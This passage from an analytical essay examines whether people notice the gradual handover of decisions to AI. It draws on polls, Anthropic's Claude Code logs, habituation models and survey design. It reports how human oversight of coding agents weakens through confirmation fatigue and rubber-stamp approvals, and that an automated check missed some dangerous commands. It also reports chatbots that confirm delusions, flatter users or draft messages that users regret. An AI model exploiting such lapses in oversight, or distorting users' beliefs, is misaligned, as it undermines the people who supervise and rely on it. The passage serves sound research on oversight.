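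General concern about AI can therefore stay steady while people come to accept handing many tasks over to it. Suppose that in 2023, 52 people in 100 are concerned about AI, mainly because software has begun to reject job applications. By 2026, software rejects applications everywhere and the same 52 no longer think about it, but they are now concerned about AI agents that hack into companies. The poll result is 52% both times, and no survey has recorded that people now accept automated hiring.

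In the ABC News poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Of the questions in these polls, this one comes closest to the fear behind *Gradual Disempowerment*. But it is about a future risk, and it doesn't show which decisions people think they are losing or whether they think they have already lost any. Someone could see the danger as entirely in the future even though software already sets their insurance premium.

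Concern can also change because of politics. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% in Pew's surveys, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The overall share rose by only five points. A new president took office in between, which is a likelier cause of these opposite shifts than anything AI systems did.

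A survey could track particular handovers of decisions to AI by asking the same people every year, for each decision on the Swiss list, whether AI should make it and whether they think it already does. If people's objections to software screening job applications shrank after they realised it was happening, that would be evidence of renormalization. People who never realised it might not change their answers about whether it should happen.

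## Usage records of delegation to AI

Usage logs record what people hand over to AI, whatever they say about it. A programmer can tell a pollster that she is more concerned than excited about AI, then let an agent change her code all afternoon without checking what it does. The company that runs the agent will still log an unsupervised session. Logs also show gradual changes in habit that people might not remember in an interview, but they don't show whether someone delegates willingly.

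Most usage records of delegation to AI belong to the companies that sell the systems. These companies decide what to publish, and outsiders can't check the underlying conversations. Anthropic has published several studies of its own logs, and much of what is known about delegation over time comes from those studies.

### Letting an agent run without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. During data collection, the program asked permission for each action by default, but users could turn these requests off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions.

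The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions therefore did so in under five months, at about five sessions a day, weekends included. For these heavy users, the share doubled in that time. Someone who starts three sessions each working day would need almost a year to reach 750, and might not change in the same way.

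If the share of sessions with manual approval kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, it would halve after about 1,800 sessions, or a year at five sessions a day. This estimate is based on two points from one curve, and nobody knows whether the decline would continue.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more. Anthropic defines a turn as the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. If experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less.

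### Why experienced users approve fewer actions

Some of the rise may come from who keeps using the program. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always let Claude Code run unsupervised and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 tire of the permission requests and leave, the share who run it unsupervised rises from 20% to 40%, though nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic's chart groups sessions by the user's experience and doesn't follow the same people over time, so it can't rule this out.

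Many people stop using AI products. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of those 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Once people like these quit, a company's logs contain no further records of them.

Users may also have had good reason to trust the agent more. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The effects of better models and greater experience are hard to separate in these data. Every account was new, so users could only reach their 750th session late in the period, when the models had improved, while beginners' sessions came from the whole period. Comparing October's beginners with January's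 would help to separate the two effects.

Better models may not be the whole explanation, Anthropic argues, because the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when the company released a new model. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

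People who know their subject delegate more per instruction. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical instruction from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve. Expertise here means understanding the task, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert even if new to Claude Code. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate or higher expertise. Some delegation therefore reflects an ability to give good instructions. However, Claude rated both the expertise and the success, and its ratings might favour people who write the kind of instructions it handles well.

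### Watching instead of approving

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users change how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The company argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

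The interruption rate is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. According to Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a typical session has about four turns, each with around ten actions by Claude. If interruptions were independent of one another, a beginner would interrupt at least once in about 19% of four-turn sessions and an experienced user in about 31%. Experienced users would still let more than two-thirds of those sessions run uninterrupted.

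Many interruptions aren't attempts to prevent harm. When Claude classified 500,000 of them, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt it. So part of the increase in interruptions would follow from the change of settings even if people watched no more closely.

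Public records from outside Anthropic suggest that most correction happens after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026) examines coding sessions that developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, agreed to make public. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%, often with corrections or reports of failures. Objecting afterwards works better for a badly written function, which the agent can rewrite, than for a command that has deleted a database.

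Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they checked their AI agents' code and actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Careful code review wouldn't reveal an action that leaves no trace in the finished code, as may happen when an agent reads a file of passwords. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but knowing about the danger evidently didn't make people check every action.

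The survey is independent of the companies, but its respondents were volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. It also took place only once, so it doesn't show whether careful reviewers had become less careful about actions over time.

### Permission requests and fading attention

The best evidence of habituation comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned and described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

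If the decline was steady, testers' vigilance halved about every 30 requests, or somewhat more slowly, since some testers had seen well over 50. A heavy user could make that many requests in a morning. The experiment measured the decline within a single session, so it doesn't show whether vigilance recovers after a night's rest.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. The people who had already seen 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case they would have caught fewer dangerous commands from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

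In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is little evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they had not become indifferent to everything it proposed. They may reject plans more often because plans contain more to disagree with, or because each task has one plan but dozens of permission requests.

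Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these numbers. It was announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests, and it argued that the check caught more dangerous commands than people did. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but noted that the check had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

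From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans used the automated check unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Before August, users who stopped approving actions had chosen to do so, but in later logs, people who never touched the settings also count as delegating. The change also resembles what critics of the *Katz* test feared in privacy law, that people's fading expectations would justify removing a protection. Users' inattention to permission requests became a reason to stop asking for permission. The change may still make users safer if the check works as well as Anthropic reports.

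### Delegating beliefs and personal decisions

People also ask chatbots whether a partner is manipulative, whether they were in the wrong and what to write to their mother. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful forms of this in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this study is about individuals, not institutions.

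The researchers define a conversation as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgments away from what they really value, or leads them to act against their values. Because transcripts seldom show what users value or what they did next, the researchers rated each conversation's potential for these effects, from none to severe. The potential is severe if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion or the user hands over decisions in many parts of life.

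The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The ratings come from a separate set of conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down.

| What the conversation could distort | Frequency of severe potential | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where distortion seems to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
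| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases were more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

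Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of any human rating of "none", "mild" or "moderate". Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture, not precise rates.

People liked these conversations at the time. But approval was below average when the transcript contained signs that users had adopted a value judgment or acted on advice. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. Because the researchers identified such cases partly by expressions of regret, low ratings are to be expected, and users who were happy with a message they sent may not have been counted. Users who came to believe something false mostly didn't regret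 it and continued to rate the conversations highly.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but remained below 10%.

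The researchers say they can't attribute the rise to any single cause. Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, at about the time the rise began, but the share then grew over several months instead of jumping. Conversations shifted towards personal subjects such as mental health, but the share also rose within those subjects. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating conversations, and existing users may have become more willing to confide in it. Only the last of these would be renormalization, and the data can't be used to test for it because they don't follow individual users.

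Sharma and colleagues also suggest that better models may have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, leaving a larger share of ratings for everything else. In their data, the share of ratings that were positive rose from about 76% in October 2024 to about 84% in November 2025. If a drop in these complaints caused the whole change, the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by only about a tenth. That alone seems too little to explain a sharp rise in any one kind.

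The paper's conclusion raises the possibility that "gradual habituation could obscure accumulating costs" until users depend on a technology they have mixed feelings about. The study can't test this because it rates each conversation separately. If someone asked Claude about one text message in March and about every text message by November, the study would treat those conversations as unconnected.

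### Following the same users over weeks

Experiments with repeated sessions can track changes in how people rely on AI, but *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) observes that most research on AI-assisted decisions measures people in a single session. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) says that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use.

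In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while a measure of their independent thinking stayed near 7%. The paper interprets this as a sign of growing reliance. But the rate at which participants questioned the AI also rose, from 12.8% at the start to a peak of 17.7% in the second week, before falling to 15.6% at the end. The AI also helped them judge misinformation during the sessions, so agreeing with it more often may have been sensible.

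Other changes come quickly and then stop growing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people either spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. People generally preferred advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the flattering AI than among those with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Most of it came from people feeling understood, not from their becoming more certain of their views.

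People can also come to think better of a chatbot just by using it. *Tailored to you* (2026) tested the effects of personalising a chatbot over several sessions. Participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and volunteered more about themselves. These changes were the same in every group, so personalisation can't explain them. Participants may have grown familiar with the chatbot or learned what it was good for.

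*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time, even though they recognised its imperfections. This suggests that they got used to relying on the system without needing to believe it was free of errors.

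## What the measured speeds imply for noticing AI delegation

Estimates of how quickly people stop reacting to a changed condition range from a few months to never:

| Domain | Response measured | Speed | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually cold weeks, United States | Tweets about the weather | Extra comments gone after about five years | Comparison of counties (Moore and colleagues) |
| The same weeks | Mood of tweets on other subjects | No sign of fading after five to ten years | The same comparison |
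| Coloured dots | Which shades people call blue | Shift visible within one session of 1,000 trials | Experiment (Levari and colleagues) |
| Death of a spouse, Germany | Life satisfaction | Most of the loss gone by the second year | Panel survey (Clark and colleagues) |
| Unemployment, German men | Life satisfaction | No clear recovery in five years | The same panel |
| Bereavement, illness and job loss, Americans over 50 | Mood | Half of the temporary effect gone in about 2 to 13 months | Panel survey (Kimball and colleagues) |
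| COVID-19, seven European countries | Perceived risk of infection | Half of a rise gone in about five months, then back within three | Repeated surveys (Röpcke and colleagues) |
| Court ruling on phone searches, United States | Expected privacy | Half of the effect gone in about seven months or less | New samples before and after |
| AI in daily life, United States | Share more concerned than excited | No fading in three years | Yearly polls (Pew Research Center) |
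| Coding agents | Sessions that run without manual approval | Share doubled in under five months among heavy users | Company logs (Anthropic) |

Averaging these speeds would make no sense. The reaction didn't fade in three rows, so they have no half-life to include. The speed in the dot experiment is measured in trials, which can't be converted into years. The phone-search figure shows how quickly people forgot a piece of news, and the figure for coding agents shows how quickly a habit spread.

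People's responses to a single condition can also move in opposite directions. *Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave?* compares two surveys of Taiwanese residents. In the second survey, people thought the disease was less severe and were less willing to take precautions, but they worried about it more. The paper rejects habituation as the reason for the decline in precautions, because people who had got used to the virus should have worried less.

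A measured decline may also have little to do with getting used to something. *Psychobehavioral Responses and Likelihood of Receiving COVID-19 Vaccines during the Pandemic* found that the share of people in Hong Kong who considered COVID-19 serious fell from 97.4% to 77.2% over five survey rounds, while belief that the disease could be cured more than tripled. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that perceived risk of infection fell from March to May 2020, then rose until August. A half-life fitted to the spring data would have predicted a further fall.

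Which speed to use therefore depends on the question. Whether the public would notice a gradual handover of decisions to AI is mainly a question about what people remark on. The weather study measured people's remarks and estimated which past years they compare the present with.

### Three ways the share could grow

Suppose a country records what share of its important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, AI systems make without a person. The weather formula can show how large a change in that share would seem to people who judge it by recent experience. This is only an illustration, because nobody has estimated how far back people look when they judge AI.

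To keep the sums simple, each of years two to eight counts equally here, whereas years two to four counted most for the weather. If S(y) is the share in year y, then:

normal share in year y = (S(y−2) + S(y−3) + … + S(y−8)) / 7

felt change in year y = S(y) − normal share in year y

The felt change is how far the current share exceeds what people consider normal.

**Steady growth.** If the share rises by g points every year, then k years ago it was S(y) − g × k. When this goes into the formula, S(y) cancels out:

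felt change = g × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8) / 7 = g × 5

The 5 is the mean lag, the average age of the years people remember. Weighting those years unequally gives the same result with a different mean lag. If the share rises by two points a year, the change people feel reaches ten points in the eighth year and then stays there. After twenty years, AI's share of all decisions has risen by 40 points, but it still seems only ten points above normal.

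The same handover seems smaller the longer it takes:

| Years taken to hand over 40% of decisions | Growth per year | Largest felt change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 40 points |
| 4 | 10 points | 36 points |
| 10 | 4 points | 20 points |
| 20 | 2 points | 10 points |
| 40 | 1 point | 5 points |

If people objected only when the share delegated to AI was more than ten percentage points above what they saw as normal, they would never object to growth of two points a year.

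If AI's share of decisions doubles every year, it was a quarter of today's level two years ago, an eighth three years ago, and so on down to 1/256 eight years ago. These seven fractions average about 7%, so about 93% of the current level counts as new. When AI makes 64% of decisions, the share people see as normal is about 4.5%, and the felt change is almost 60 points.

People would almost certainly notice that, but they might notice late. When the share is 4%, they would feel a change of less than four points. With the same ten-point threshold, they would first object when the share reached 16%, and two years later it would be 64%.

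When growth stops, the felt change falls to zero after eight years, because by then all the remembered years are at the new level. If steady growth of two points a year ends at 40%, the felt change falls from ten points to eight after one year and about three after four. If the doubling ends at 64%, it falls from almost 60 points to 28 after four years.

People alarmed by the fast handover would therefore lose about half of their surprise in four years. Moore and colleagues note that policy tends to advance during "windows of opportunity" when the public is paying attention. They infer that these windows may be short for climate policy, and the same would apply to policy on AI delegation.

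By this arithmetic, the slower a handover is, the more likely people are to miss it. This holds regardless of the exact weights, because anyone who compares the present with a limited stretch of the past will find a given change smaller if it is spread over more years.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Helson assumed that people judge by ratios, and if they do, steady growth becomes harder to notice as it continues. When people see 10% as normal, a rise to 20% doubles the share, but when they see 70% as normal, a rise to 80% increases it by only a seventh. A share that doubles every year would always seem about fourteen times the level people see as normal, even while it was tiny.

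People may also have a shorter memory for AI than for the weather, because many of them use AI every day. If they compared what AI does now with what it did six months earlier, growth of two percentage points a year would feel like one point, and less than a third of a share that doubles every year would seem new. Even a fast handover of work to AI could then seem modest.

### How AI delegation differs from the weather

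AI delegation is often invisible and sometimes voluntary, unlike a cold January, which everyone in a county feels and nobody chose. Delegation is also useful, and people argue about it in the news.

People are less likely to notice AI delegation because much of it is hidden. Henrique Ferraz de Arruda and Yamir Moreno, in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe people's interactions with chatbots as "largely private and unobserved". Neighbours can talk about a cold week, but they can't see how many people on their street asked a chatbot whether to see a doctor.

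Even the people who delegate may miss the change. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes clinicians who used AI to plan cancer treatment. Their behaviour changed in ways that the usual performance measures didn't register, which the paper calls "asymptomatic effects". In routine cases, even sceptics thought it was rational to trust the AI and move faster. One physicist noticed a change only by reflecting on his own work, and thought that after a few months his intuition for a good plan was "getting a bit lazy".

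People can't get used to a handover to AI that they don't know about. If a handover of 40 points stayed secret for twenty years, the share the public considers normal would still be zero. When the news came out, people would feel a change of 40 points, compared with ten if they had watched it happen. Secrecy therefore makes a handover less noticeable at first but can make the eventual reaction much stronger.

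People who ask a chatbot to write their emails have agreed to each step, so they have little reason to complain, but they may still end up with habits they wouldn't have chosen at the start. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) calls this drift, a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline. Drift can change what people delegate and how carefully they check the results. In the paper's example, someone begins by exploring arguments with an AI system and later shares unverified political claims that the system supports.

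Benefit claimants can't choose how the office handles their claims, so they are more like people in a cold county. Those whom the software wrongly refuses have a reason to complain each time it happens. Unemployed German men, who also had a daily reason to be dissatisfied, didn't get used to their situation. But if the software makes few mistakes, most claimants will have nothing to complain about, and the few who do may not know that others have the same complaint.

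People are less likely to object to AI when it is useful, sometimes for good reasons. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can give people access to expertise they couldn't otherwise afford and can improve poor decisions. If people stop worrying because the systems work well, their silence doesn't mean they have stopped paying attention.

AI's usefulness also removes a signal from the weather study, where people's persistent bad mood suggested that they were uncomfortable even when they said nothing. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who rely on AI experience only the convenience and the outcome, and don't notice their own ability declining. It predicts that they may eventually experience their dependence as a preference, in which case a researcher who measured their mood would find nothing wrong.

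That prediction remains untested, and Margondai and colleagues call the evidence behind their theory "convergent rather than conclusive". They also consider the objection that people have worried about every such technology since Plato had Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful. They answer that writing replaced only memory and calculators only arithmetic, whereas AI can replace judgment. This is a good reason to expect larger effects, but it doesn't show that people will fail to notice them.

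News coverage makes people more likely to notice AI delegation. A newspaper can compare this year with twenty years ago, which a person relying on recent experience wouldn't do. It can also warn people about a handover before it happens. But editors have no obvious day to report a rise of two points a year, as they do when an AI agent breaks into a company. Coverage may therefore keep people worried about AI in general without telling them whether AI sets their insurance premiums.

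The weather formula probably overstates how much people notice software making decisions in the background, at least until somebody reveals it. It may understate how much they notice visible cases that are often in the news, such as driverless taxis. The formula is least helpful for private chatbot use, because there is no public condition for people to comment on. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno caution that most existing studies measure intentions or self-reported use. Such studies don't yet show that people widely let AI make important decisions for them.

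### Public opinion as a warning signal

Governments and AI companies might treat public alarm as a sign that a handover has gone too far, but whether this works depends on what pollsters ask. Suppose they ask every year, "Compared with a few years ago, do computers make more of the decisions that affect you?" If the share rises steadily by two points a year, people always feel a ten-point change, so their answers should be about the same when software makes 20% of decisions and when it makes 80%. Pew's question about "increased use" has a similar weakness.

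A question that describes a fixed arrangement avoids this problem, because respondents don't need to remember what used to be normal. Two examples are:

1. "Before the benefits office where you live turns down an application, does a member of staff read it, with the time and the power to approve it?" (Always, usually, rarely, never, don't know)
2. "Suppose a computer program reads applications for benefits and turns some people down. No member of staff reads an application unless the person appeals. Should the office be allowed to work this way?" (Definitely, probably, probably not, definitely not)

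The first question measures what people think is happening, and the second what they accept. If the office hands over another two percentage points of its decisions to AI each year, the correct answer to the first question will change by 40 points in twenty years, however normal each step seemed.

The wording leaves out the term "AI" because its meaning may change. As automated decisions become common, people may stop counting the simpler ones as AI, much as students narrowed their idea of blue when blue dots became common. A question about "decisions made by AI" would then miss part of the growth in automated decisions. Asking respondents to keep their standard constant probably wouldn't solve this, since it didn't stop students from broadening their idea of blue when blue dots became rare. Levari and colleagues note that some concepts, such as what counts as a felony or a tumour, should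 stay the same however common the examples are, and a warning signal needs a concept of that kind.

Avoiding words like "normal" and "appropriate" also helps, including in surveys of experts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that where an industry has no mature standard, its current practice becomes the baseline. An expert asked whether a company's oversight is adequate may judge it against competitors, whose standards could have slipped at the same time.

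The first question covers time and power because a person can be formally involved without deciding anything. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that under pressure a supervised system can become a "rubber-stamp process", in which someone quickly approves whatever the machine proposes. If the question were only whether a human was involved, the answer could stay "yes" throughout the handover.

The Swiss survey asked about particular decisions and found that opposition grew within 17 months, which is some evidence that questions of this kind can detect a change. No survey has yet shown whether they would also detect a slow decline in objections over ten or twenty years.

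The two questions are most useful when asked together and compared with the office's own records. If the records show that software now decides half of all claims, but most people still think staff read every application, the public hasn't had a chance to object. If people know about the software and fewer of them object each year, they have either got used to it or learned that it works. As with COVID-19, it would help to ask people to estimate the danger, in this case how many of every 100 refusals they think are mistakes.

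Comparing regions could also show whether people are getting used to automated decisions. *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic* relates perceived risk in the 16 German states to the infection rate and the number of days that had passed, using 336 pairs of observations from August 2020 to April 2022. Researchers could do the same with objections to automated decisions if local offices adopted the software at different times and published the share of decisions it made. If people objected less to the same share in later years, the public's reaction would be fading, though the comparison wouldn't show why.

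Surveys can't measure changes that people don't notice in themselves, so researchers studying those changes need to watch what people do. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest testing how often people follow an AI recommendation that conflicts with their own earlier view or with expert advice, and whether they spend less time looking for alternatives. They also suggest asking people to justify the decision in their own words.

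A drop in skill can be measured even if nobody notices it. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After several months, the doctors found fewer adenomas in procedures without AI. This was an observational study, so something else could have caused the decline. But the researchers could detect it because they measured the doctors' performance without AI both before and after the AI was introduced.
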